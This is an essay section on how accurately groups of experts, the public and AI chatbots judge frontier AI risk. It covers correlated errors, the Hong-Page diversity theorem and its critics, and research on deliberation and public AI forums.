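No published study seems to have measured how strongly AI experts' errors about risk are correlated. The evidence that they think alike is indirect and mostly concerns safety researchers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) studies these researchers as a single "epistemic community". It traces the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to concern about human extinction. It finds that these ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

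*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this study to warn of a monoculture, pointing to close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths. These accounts identify ways an error could spread, but a well-founded belief could spread in the same ways. None of them compares the researchers' judgments with what later happened.

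Laboratory staff have further reasons to make the same errors. They see the same internal test results, and their employer profits if a model is safe enough to sell. That incentive might bias them towards optimism, while people who have built careers on warning about AI might be biased towards pessimism. If so, a panel drawn from both groups could be more accurate than either group alone, because their errors would partly offset each other.

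AI experts don't all agree, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 safety researchers, academics and industry professionals to find out what divides them. But disagreement doesn't show that each expert judges independently. Suppose a thousand experts form two equal camps, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 within each camp and zero between camps. Together they are equivalent to only about five independent experts. Each camp alone is equivalent to about 2.5, so hearing from the other camp is far more useful than hearing from more members of the same one.

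Even moderate correlation between votes greatly weakens the case for an electorate of experts. If the votes of the 37-member panel have a correlation of 0.3 because its members follow a leader as competent as they are, the panel's accuracy falls from over 99.99 per cent to about 81 per cent, barely better than the 80 per cent of a single expert. A panel chosen from several countries and disciplines could recover much of the lost accuracy, but only if its members had also learned from different evidence.

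### Whether the public's errors are less correlated

The same test applies to the public, but the available figures come from subjects other than AI risk. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasting crowds. A crowd of any size is then no more accurate than about ten independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.1, or about three at 0.3.

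Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that ten people judging how pairs of sentences were related were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which implies correlations between their errors of about 0.08 to 0.16. This probably understates how often people err together, because the study treated whatever most of 100 people had said as correct, so it did not count errors that most of them shared.

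Errors about frontier AI may be more correlated than errors about sentences, because most people have no direct experience of the dangers and learn about them from the same news. Caplan's evidence of systematic errors about toxicology and the widespread belief that chatbots consult a database suggest that lay mistakes on technical subjects often lean in the same direction.

Experts and outsiders can also share an error. Machine-learning researchers and most other people underestimated the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023. Superforecasters, who lack special domain knowledge but have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated it too. Combining these groups' judgments would not have removed the error.

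There is no good evidence that the public's errors about AI risk are less correlated than the experts'. But the public has more varied occupations and experiences, which should make its errors more independent when people can draw on what they have seen themselves. This variety helps people judge how hospital networks fail, but helps much less in judging whether an AI model can evade its monitors.

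### When everyone asks the same AI advisers

A chatbot can act as an opinion leader for people who never meet. Those who ask one about the dangers of frontier AI may be consulting a product of the company whose judgment is in question. Recent tests show that different chatbots' errors are not independent, which limits how much asking several of them can reduce the problem.

Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority answer was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent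 for a simulated panel with independent errors.

Using models from different companies helped little, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The result also doesn't depend on treating popular opinion as correct, because on another test, which had a fixed answer key, the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

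Language models often fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answer. Two people who each pick a wrong option at random on a four-option question will agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on about 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so as AI advisers improve, they will make fewer errors but will not necessarily become more independent.

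Agreement was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best model's 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a user without the answer key could not have known which model to trust.

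Forecasting is closer to estimating risk. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for probabilities on 568 questions that had already been resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. But this measure overstates how similar their judgment is. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss, though neither has made a mistake. The models did share a bias, since all three overestimated how often the events would happen.

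Shared errors make agreement less reassuring. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that users can see that their advisers agree, but not whether the advisers reached the answer independently or failed together. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. The rate would have been about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

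These errors matter for a vote only if people adopt them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that the AI adviser nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

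In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, compared with only 3 per cent for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76. Paying people for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones reduced the harm but didn't remove it. This is a serious problem for the hope that poorly informed voters will abstain, because people who would have stayed out of the vote may instead confidently cast the same mistaken vote.

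People are harder to mislead when they already have a view. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's correct answer, the person kept it 80 per cent of the time. By contrast, Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes a "cognitive surrender" experiment with 359 participants in which people followed wrong AI advice 79.8 per cent of the time. Many questions about frontier models probably resemble the questions in that experiment more than the medical ones, since most people have no prior opinion about whether a particular safeguard works.

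It is not clear that AI advice has already made human crowds less accurate. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. After allowing for the crowd's movement towards the truth, Spiro detected no shift towards the models' errors. But the study compared forecasts from before the launch with the first ones made after 1 February 2023, when few people had used chatbots for long. It also had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are better forecasters than most people.

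Adding AI to a group could also make the group more accurate if the AI's errors differ from people's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) discusses work by Abels and Lenaerts (2025), who examined whether mixed groups of people and models could combine the strengths of both. Individual models tend to be more accurate than individual people, but people's judgments are more varied.

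Berger and colleagues tested a way to preserve that variety. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. But it did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person made the same mistake as the AI about half the time. Cases that mislead a model often mislead people too, even when they judge separately. An assembly or expert panel could record its members' judgments before anyone consults a chatbot, but this would not remove errors members had already picked up from the same news or training.

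## Whether diverse problem solvers beat the ablest ones

Voting and averaging combine answers that people already hold. A group can also search for an answer together, with each member trying to improve on what the others have found. A weak member may be valuable in such a search because she can make progress where all the stronger members are stuck. Landemore relies on the formal model of this effect that Hong and Page (2004) built in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

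### How the model works

Imagine a ring of 2,000 positions. Each position stands for a possible solution to a problem and has a random value between 0 and 100. The aim is to find a position with as high a value as possible.

Each problem solver, or agent, is a simple search rule made up of three different numbers from 1 to 12 in a fixed order. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such rules. An agent with the rule (1, 4, 11) that starts at position 194 first checks the position one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks four steps ahead of its current position, then 11, then one again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value.

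Hong and Page measured an agent's ability by starting it from every position and averaging the values at which it stopped. In a group, the first agent searches until it is stuck, the second continues from there, and they keep taking turns until no member can find an improvement. The group's score is the average value at which it stops.

Hong and Page compared a group of the most capable agents with a random group of the same size. The table gives the average scores over 50 trials.

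| Group size and longest possible step | Ablest agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps of up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, steps of up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, steps of up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random group won each time, though by a smaller margin when the groups were larger. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine on 1,000 different rings. The random group scored higher on 97.6 per cent of the rings.

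The ablest agents lose because they resemble one another. On one of Grim and colleagues' rings, all nine of the ablest agents used the steps 4 and 12, and together they used only five different steps. Nine random agents would use about 11 of the 12 possible steps on average. A group gets stuck only where none of its members' steps leads to a higher value, so a group with more steps to try gets stuck in fewer places.

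### An example with three engineers

A smaller case, adapted from one by the mathematician Álvaro Romaniega, shows how a weaker member can help stronger ones when they get stuck. Three engineers are looking for the best of four safeguards, A, B, C and D, which are worth 10, 60, 70 and 100. The table shows where each engineer ends up when working alone from a given starting point.

| Starting point | Ada stops at | Ben stops at | Cleo stops at |
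|---|---|---|---|
| A (10) | B | B | A |
| B (60) | B | B | C |
| C (70) | D | C | C |
| D (100) | D | D | D |
| Average value reached | 80 | 72.5 | 62.5 |

Ada and Ben are the two most able individuals, but both get stuck at B. Together they average 80, the same as Ada alone. Cleo is the least able of the three, but she can get from B to C, and Ada can get from C to D. So Ada and Cleo together reach the best safeguard from every starting point and average 100.

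Cleo's contribution depends on who else is in the group. If she works with Ben, they stop at C, and their average is 77.5, lower than Ada's alone. Diversity helps Cleo and Ada because each can continue where the other stops, and because Ada recognises that C is better than B once Cleo points it out.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes a problem with a single best answer, and it needs several further conditions, some of which they left implicit:

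- Every agent is competent, in the sense that it never ends with a worse answer than the one it started from.
- The problem is difficult, so no agent finds the best answer from every starting point.
- Whenever an answer is not the best, at least one kind of agent can improve on it.
- One kind of agent is the ablest, with no tie for first place.
- All agents agree about which of any two answers is better.
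- A group stops only where every member is stuck, and several copies of one agent achieve no more than a single copy.

Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group is certain or almost certain to beat an equally large group of the ablest agents from a bigger pool. The engineers meet the conditions, so they illustrate the proof. Suppose there are unlimited copies of Ada, Ben and Cleo, and someone draws 20 engineers at random. The group has about a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one of each, and a group with all three always finds D. If someone instead draws 1,000 engineers and keeps the ablest 20, those 20 are all Adas, because about a third of the 1,000 are. They get stuck where one Ada would and score 80.

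The assumption of competence is stronger than it sounds, because it rules out people who make things worse, for example by persuading the others to abandon a good safeguard for a bad one. In the simulation, even the weakest agents are nearly as able as the best. In one typical run, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, while a position picked at random would be worth 50 on average. A random group of these agents therefore gains diversity with very little loss of ability. The loss could be far greater if laypeople were asked to design a technical safeguard.

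### What the critics say

Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions guarantee that the more diverse group wins. It compares a group that contains every kind of agent with copies of one agent that, by assumption, sometimes fails. Thompson adds that the theorem doesn't apply to an employer who cannot clone job applicants. Ten copies of a house-painting program might all paint the same wall, but ten human painters would divide the work.

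She also found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. They require that some agent moves away from any answer short of the best, but if two answers have equal value, an agent can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the group can stay stuck below the best answer. The theorem holds if no two answers have equal value.

Thompson's third complaint is that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation. An agent at the second-highest position on the ring can improve only by jumping to the highest. With 2,000 positions and steps of up to 20, that jump is possible on only about one ring in a hundred. On the rest, no agent can improve from the second-highest position, which violates the theorem's assumption that some agent always can.

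She explained the simulation's result by arguing that random choice often improves algorithms, whether or not it produces diversity. To test this, she built groups that were as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than a typical random group.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, focuses on the gap between the theorem and the claims people base on it. Hong and Page introduce their result with an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and can hire either the 20 who rank just below the top scorer or 20 chosen at random. The theorem instead compares a "best" group made up of copies of one person with a random group large enough to include that person too.

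Romaniega also doubts that the assumptions suit real people. Under them, a hundred Einsteins would achieve no more than one. To show how much the result depends on such assumptions, he proves an opposite theorem, in which there are no copies and members can contradict each other, so a group can reach deadlock. In this theorem, a less diverse group that has kept all its ability outperforms a fully diverse group that has lost a little. He doesn't think we can draw conclusions about society from this theorem either.

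### Which criticisms survive

Thompson's claim about randomness has not held up. Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares two rules position by position, so it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though both use the same three steps. The philosopher Daniel Singer proposed counting how many of the available steps a group covers. When Grim and colleagues chose groups for maximum coverage, these groups clearly outperformed random ones, so variety in the steps explains the result better than randomness does.

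The charge that the theorem is trivial is harder to settle. Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, reply that the conclusion of every theorem, including Condorcet's, is contained in its premises, and that a trivial result can still correct a common mistake. People do tend to assume that the best team consists of the best individuals. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the theorem is obvious, but it doesn't address Romaniega's complaint that it compares different groups from the ones in the hiring example.

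Grim and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the simulation as the main evidence, since it compares ten different able agents with ten random ones. They also cite a 2017 paper in which Daniel Kuehn argued that Thompson's objections barely affect how political theorists use the result. That defence works for theorists who claim only that a diverse group can sometimes beat an abler one, but not for anyone who says mathematics has proved that diverse groups are better in general. Page came close to saying this when he compared the claim to 1 + 1 = 2.

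Thompson's complaint that the model is artificial also partly holds. Grim and colleagues point out that one could say the same of almost any computer model in the social sciences, but they agree that nobody can base a policy on the model without evidence that the real problem resembles it.

### When ability carries over to new problems

Grim and colleagues raise a more damaging objection, which is that the ablest agents in Hong and Page's model are not experts, so beating them is not the same as beating experts. A real expert can be expected to do well on new problems in the same field. Because the values on Hong and Page's ring are random, an agent that does well on one ring does so by luck and is no more likely than others to do well on the next.

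To bring expertise into the model, Grim and colleagues made the ring smoother. They gave random values only to positions some distance apart and joined these with straight slopes, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. Problem solvers who did well on one ring now tended to do well on others. Once the randomly valued positions were more than about four steps apart on average, the ablest group did better than the randomly chosen one. The difference was small but consistent, for instance 0.760 against 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1.

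Even on smooth rings, diversity regained its advantage in some conditions. With random positions about eight apart, the random group won again when agents could choose from a wider range of steps, up to 24. Diversity also regained its advantage when agents worked together in what Grim and colleagues call a tournament. All members search from the same point at once, the group adopts the best result, and everyone starts again from there. Larger groups also favoured diversity, and in many cases a mixture of able and random agents beat either kind alone.

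Landemore and Sakai reviewed ten studies, selected from 2,662 publications, that replicated Hong and Page's model or analysed it mathematically. The simulations broadly show that diverse groups do better when a problem is unpredictable, meaning that one solution's value is a poor guide to the value of similar ones, while able groups tend to do better when it is predictable. In one study, Bennett Holman and colleagues found that the best group of nine for a moderately or highly predictable problem was 80 to 90 per cent experts if members worked in a relay, but 30 to 50 per cent in a tournament.

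This agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent studies would be, because five of the ten used versions of the same simulation and any fault in it would affect all five. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's work in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that such models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability.

Landemore and Sakai nevertheless use the pattern to divide political questions between citizens and experts. They measure unpredictability by how often newspaper articles about a policy area mention uncertainty. By this standard, health care is among the least predictable areas and should go to citizens, while national security is among the most predictable and should go to experts. The index is a poor guide, because newspapers may call a subject uncertain even if some people are consistently better at it than others.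 Frontier AI would probably score as very uncertain, but this wouldn't show that skill in testing one model is useless for testing the next.

### From diverse groups to everyone

Landemore extends Hong and Page's result from small teams to whole societies in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013) and in related papers. She argues that cognitive diversity contributes more to a group's success than its members' average ability does. Because nobody can predict which problems a society will face, nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking it will need. She concludes that the easiest way to get enough diversity is to include everyone, or a random sample where that is impractical. She calls this conclusion "numbers trump ability".

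She and Sakai acknowledge that nobody had formally proved it. They find some support for it in the simulations, where larger groups cover more of the available steps and can improve even as their members' average ability falls.

But in the simulations, the gain from adding agents shrinks quickly. Doubling Hong and Page's random group from ten agents to 20 raised its score only from 94.53 to 94.72. Ten random agents use about 11.3 of the 12 possible steps on average, and 20 use nearly all of them, so even a million agents would do barely better. If AI risk is like this, Landemore's argument supports a citizens' assembly more than mass participation.

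The number of participants matters much more when the useful knowledge is rare. Suppose one person in a thousand knows something that would help a stuck group make progress. An assembly of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, but an open consultation of the whole country would reach many of them. Landemore's conclusion is strongest in this situation, but it supports inviting everyone to contribute, not giving everyone an equal say in the result. If organisers can guess who has the missing knowledge, for instance the people who maintain hospital networks, asking them directly is easier than asking everybody.

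Landemore's argument also depends on no participant making the group's answer worse. She has written that one more voice, "howsoever uninformed", will at most delay the discussion, because the other members will filter out bad contributions. The theorem assumes that no agent ever makes an answer worse and that all agents agree on what is better, but this may not hold among the engineers. Suppose a fourth engineer, Dan, mistakenly thinks that B is better than C. If he speaks just after Cleo, he takes the group back to B each time she moves it to C, and Ada never gets the chance to find D.

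Romaniega finds Landemore's position inconsistent. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the best answer. Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely produces unanimity, so she cannot also hold that real deliberation meets the assumptions. He adds that uncertainty about future problems is equally a reason to require a minimum of ability, since the people included may be unable to handle those problems.

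Adding people cannot make up for a shortage of relevant ideas either. *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces*, a mathematical study of team problem solving, shows that even a team of unlimited size may fail if its members are not creative enough.

Jonathan Benson, a political theorist, argued in 2021 that diversity helps less as problems become more complex, partly because people find it harder to tell whether a proposed answer is an improvement. Marcolino, a computer scientist, makes a similar point about Hong and Page's model, in which agents know the value of each solution they find. In complex problems, agents don't know these values, so they have to combine their opinions in some other way, such as voting. A group that is stuck may then reject a suggestion that would have led it to a better solution.

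*The more the merrier?*, a study that combined people's separate answers without discussion, found that larger groups may not be preferable for complex problems with low demonstrability, where someone with the right answer cannot easily show the others that it is right.

### Diversity and ability in a vote

The relay cannot help a group that must choose between two options, such as releasing a model or holding it back, because there is no intermediate answer for one member to find and another to improve. Landemore and Sakai's review includes a 2015 paper in which John Weymark concludes that Hong and Page's theorem is irrelevant to such decisions.

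A diverse group can still beat an abler one in a vote if its members' errors are less correlated. Suppose nine specialists each have a competence of 0.8, but copying an equally competent leader gives their votes a correlation of 0.3. Their majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. Nine independent voters with a competence of only 0.7 do better, at 90 per cent, and they would still do better with any competence above about 0.66.

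This leaves room for specialists from neighbouring fields, but not for a small group of poorly informed laypeople. If nine independent voters each have a 52 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right only about 55 per cent of the time. Consistent with this, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a 2012 simulation study, summarises earlier research as finding that diversity tends to matter more when people estimate a quantity, and ability when they solve difficult technical or mathematical problems.

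### Which judgments about AI risk resemble a shared search

Choosing safeguards comes closest to Hong and Page's model. In the example of an AI model that can find security flaws, one engineer might propose a filter on suspicious requests, a second might find a way round it, and a third might close the gap. Each can often show the others that a change helps by attacking the system before and after the change. This test is imperfect because a safeguard that survives every known attack may fail against a new one. People may also disagree about whether a safer system is worth the delay to customers, and then they no longer share a standard for what is better.

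Hazard identification is also a search, but it produces a list rather than a single answer. A new item doesn't displace the old ones, so a weak contributor can do less damage than Dan did, mainly by taking up others' time with false alarms. Members can also add a hazard without first agreeing on which one is worst. These differences make hazard identification better suited than the model's task to people who know one thing that the specialists don't.

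The other tasks fit badly. Someone who raises the estimated chance of a hospital attack from 1 to 3 per cent cannot demonstrate that the new figure is better, so others cannot safely work from it. People with different values may rank the same answers about acceptable risk differently. Checking a developer's conduct depends more on access to the records than on skill in searching them.

Even for safeguards, the result supports choosing a more varied set of experts over a random selection of the public. The model's agents use different methods but have nearly equal ability. Security researchers, hospital engineers and criminologists from several countries might come close to that description. Most members of the public would not, because they could not propose or recognise a technical improvement. A hospital technician might still belong in the group if she knows how staff get round security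 rules when they are in a hurry.

How much variety such a group needs depends on whether skill carries over from one AI system to the next. Developers could test this by inviting many people to attack successive models and recording who finds the serious flaws. If the same few people kept succeeding, Grim and colleagues' smoother rings would be the better comparison, and the group should consist mostly of those people. If the successful attackers changed with every model, past results would be a poor reason to exclude anyone. An open contest also resembles a tournament, in which diverse groups do relatively well, and nobody has to judge the contestants beforehand, because they can show that they have found a flaw by producing an attack that works.

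## What discussion adds to a group's judgment

Few judgments about AI risk can be proved as clearly as a working attack proves that a safeguard has failed. On most other questions, the members of a group have to persuade one another with facts and arguments. Discussion can improve or worsen their judgments before they vote or average their estimates.

### How discussion can correct mistakes

Discussion lets people pool facts. In the example of a model that finds security flaws, one panel member may know that hospitals take months to install fixes, and another may know that the model finds flaws in software that hospitals use. Together these facts suggest that attackers would have months to exploit each flaw. If the panel voted without discussion, its members would miss this because none of them knew both facts.

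Discussion can also expose weak reasons. Landemore and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in 2012 that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. People easily find arguments for what they already believe and rarely examine them closely, but they examine arguments for views they reject more carefully. Someone who thinks alone, or talks only with people who agree, therefore tends to become more confident without becoming more accurate. When a group disagrees, the same bias is useful because each side looks for flaws that the other has overlooked in its own arguments.

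In a discussion, each side has to answer the other's objections, and listeners may learn from the exchange. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few laypeople know well. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one. Some then read a short debate in which two copies of an AI model defended opposite statements, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Others questioned a single AI adviser that defended one statement, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

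The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the people who read debates happened to start ten points lower. They finished nine points ahead, which could be chance with fewer than 100 people in each condition. But accuracy also rose in another condition after people read debates, from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent, which makes a real benefit more likely. They then discussed the question in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy barely changed. Perhaps they had already read the arguments they would have given one another.

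### Why a few small discussions can beat a large crowd

Discussion had a much larger effect on numerical estimates. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested this effect on 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Working alone, everyone first had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

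The researchers analysed the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49 per cent smaller than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. Answering a second time doesn't explain the gain, because second answers to the questions nobody had discussed reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 per cent.

The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers, so discussion reduced the shared error that averaging leaves in place. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, and they gave much lower ratings to averaging their numbers as a description of what they had done. If a group is estimating a tower's height, for example, one person who proposes counting the floors can improve everyone's guess at once.

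Discussion also made answers more similar within groups and more different between them. Combining answers from people in separate groups therefore worked better than combining answers from people who had talked to one another, and reduced the error by a further 26 per cent on average. For judgments about AI, this favours several separate panels over one large one. The advantage would shrink if all the panels received the same mistaken briefing.

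Earlier research had suggested that people should not influence one another at all. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as Switzerland's population density and revise their answers over several rounds. Students who saw other people's estimates gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but their average did not become reliably more accurate.

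Joshua Becker and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2017 study with more than 1,300 participants. When everyone in a network had equal influence, the average became more accurate as people revised their estimates, because those whose first estimates were better tended to change them less and the others moved towards them. When everybody could see one central person's estimate, the average moved towards it, which helped only if that estimate was better than the group's. The two teams disagree about groups with equal influence, but neither result supports letting a prominent scientist or a developer's representative speak first.

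Becker's explanation requires people to have some sense of how reliable their own opinions are. The debate experiments offer some evidence that they do on unfamiliar topics. After reading a debate, 61 per cent of all participants were right, compared with 75 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. But people whose confidence comes from a chatbot's wrong answer could make a group's judgment less accurate.

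Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions on which people can easily judge an answer and have no reason to vote strategically. Estimates of AI risk are often hard to judge, and people often have reasons to answer strategically. Even AI experts and superforecasters who spent months discussing AI risk largely failed to persuade one another. A minute of discussion would be even less likely to settle a disagreement about whether a model will evade its monitors. It might help more with estimating how many hospitals use a particular program, because someone can explain how to work out the answer.

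### Why groups overlook what only one member knows

People often fail to pool the facts they hold. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. When every student received all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the strongest candidate. When the researchers divided the information about some of that candidate's good qualities among the students, fewer than a quarter of the groups did, even though the members of each group together still had all the information.

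Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, because the best option stays hidden until people combine what they know. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Li Lu and colleagues found that groups facing one were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

Suppose a panel of four is deciding whether to sell a model to everyone or only to vetted customers. All four know the same three advantages of selling to everyone, and each also knows a different drawback. If the seven facts matter equally, the panel should restrict sales, but each member knows three reasons to sell to everyone and only one reason not to.

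Discussion can leave that impression in place even if nobody conceals anything. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact known to one person has only a 30 per cent chance. On average, the panel hears 2.3 of the three advantages but only 1.2 of the four drawbacks.

Groups tend to miss facts that only one member knows, which is a serious problem for the argument that a varied group will notice more. If a hospital technician joins a panel because she knows something the specialists don't, the organisers need to ask her for it directly, preferably before the others have settled on an answer.

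### When deliberating jurors reach the wrong verdict

People who willingly share what they know can still mislead a group if only one side speaks. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) extends Condorcet's jury theorem to voters who share evidence before they decide. In its model, each fact supports one of two options, and the better option is the one that more facts support. Each voter starts with the same number of randomly drawn facts and prefers the option that most of those facts support.

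The group then votes. Anyone who disagrees with the majority discloses every fact they know that supports their side, while the majority says nothing. Everybody adds the new facts to those they already had, and the group votes again. This continues until nobody disagrees or the dissenters have nothing new to disclose.

Suppose there are 100 facts, 60 in favour of restricting a model and 40 in favour of releasing it, and each member of a very large group knows five. About 69 per cent of members initially favour restriction, so the majority is almost certainly right. But the dissenters together know all 40 facts for release, and they disclose all of them. Everyone now knows 40 facts for release and at most five for restriction, so the whole group switches to release. Because nobody now dissents, the evidence for restriction is never disclosed, and the group remains unanimously wrong.

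The outcome depends on how much people know before they start. The table applies the theorem to this example, using odd numbers of facts to avoid ties.

| Facts each person knows at first | First vote | Vote after one round | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 39 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 41 to 63 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 69 or more | Right | Right | Right |

In the middle row, a few people know enough facts for restriction to keep supporting it after the first round. As dissenters, they now disclose all 60 facts on their side, and everyone else switches back. Bauer and Haret think the first row may be the most realistic, since people rarely know so much of the evidence before a discussion. In their simulations, poorly informed groups did better when evidence for the better option was somewhat harder to find, because its supporters then started in the minority and had a reason to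 speak.

The model leaves out strategic behaviour, and its members, unlike real people, cannot reject evidence or wonder what the silent majority knows. But the failure is simple to fix within the model by asking both sides for their evidence before anyone votes again. If all 100 facts came out, every member would favour restriction. A release panel should therefore hear the reasons for the majority's view as well as the objections to it, even when most members think the case is obvious.

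### Whether discussion makes people more extreme

After a discussion, members of a group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarisation. It happens because most of the arguments members hear support that view, and because some people adopt a stronger position to win the others' approval. In an experiment in Colorado, Sunstein and two colleagues had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change and other issues in separate groups. Afterwards, the views of the two cities' residents were further apart.

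Discussion within any group of like-minded people may make them surer of what they already believe without giving them new evidence. This could happen to a developer's own staff if most of them think a model is safe, or to activists who oppose the developer and think the model is unsafe.

Moderated groups with mixed membership seem to behave differently. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample answers a survey, studies balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examined four such polls in the United States, covering 65 proposals on subjects including climate policy, taxes and chatbots. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale.

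Hewitt and colleagues also had 4,088 Americans discuss the same proposals with chatbots. These conversations shifted average opinions in broadly the same direction as the polls had, but they didn't narrow the gap between the parties. Perhaps people change their minds in response to information in both settings, but move closer together only when they meet others who disagree. But the polls also lasted much longer than the chatbot conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of meeting other people.

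The polls show that discussion doesn't have to polarise a group, but a narrower gap between Democrats and Republicans isn't evidence of greater accuracy. They might have moved towards the truth, or towards an error in the material that both had read.

### What public forums on AI have measured

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab have used the same method to ask the public about AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend forum in October 2023 with participants from four countries. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which set out arguments for and against 38 proposals. Participants met in small video groups, where software managed the speaking order and encouraged quieter members to talk. They then put questions to panels of experts.

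Later forums followed a similar design. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers one on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. The lab held two more in November 2025. One was about AI glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The other brought in Microsoft, Cohere and other companies to discuss agents (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *People Shaping AI*).

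| Forum | Participants | Main question | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What principles should guide chatbots' behaviour towards users? | Majorities in all four countries opposed secretly using chatbots to help with personal relationships |
| October 2024 | More than 1,000 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How should agents and users interact? | The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in every country |
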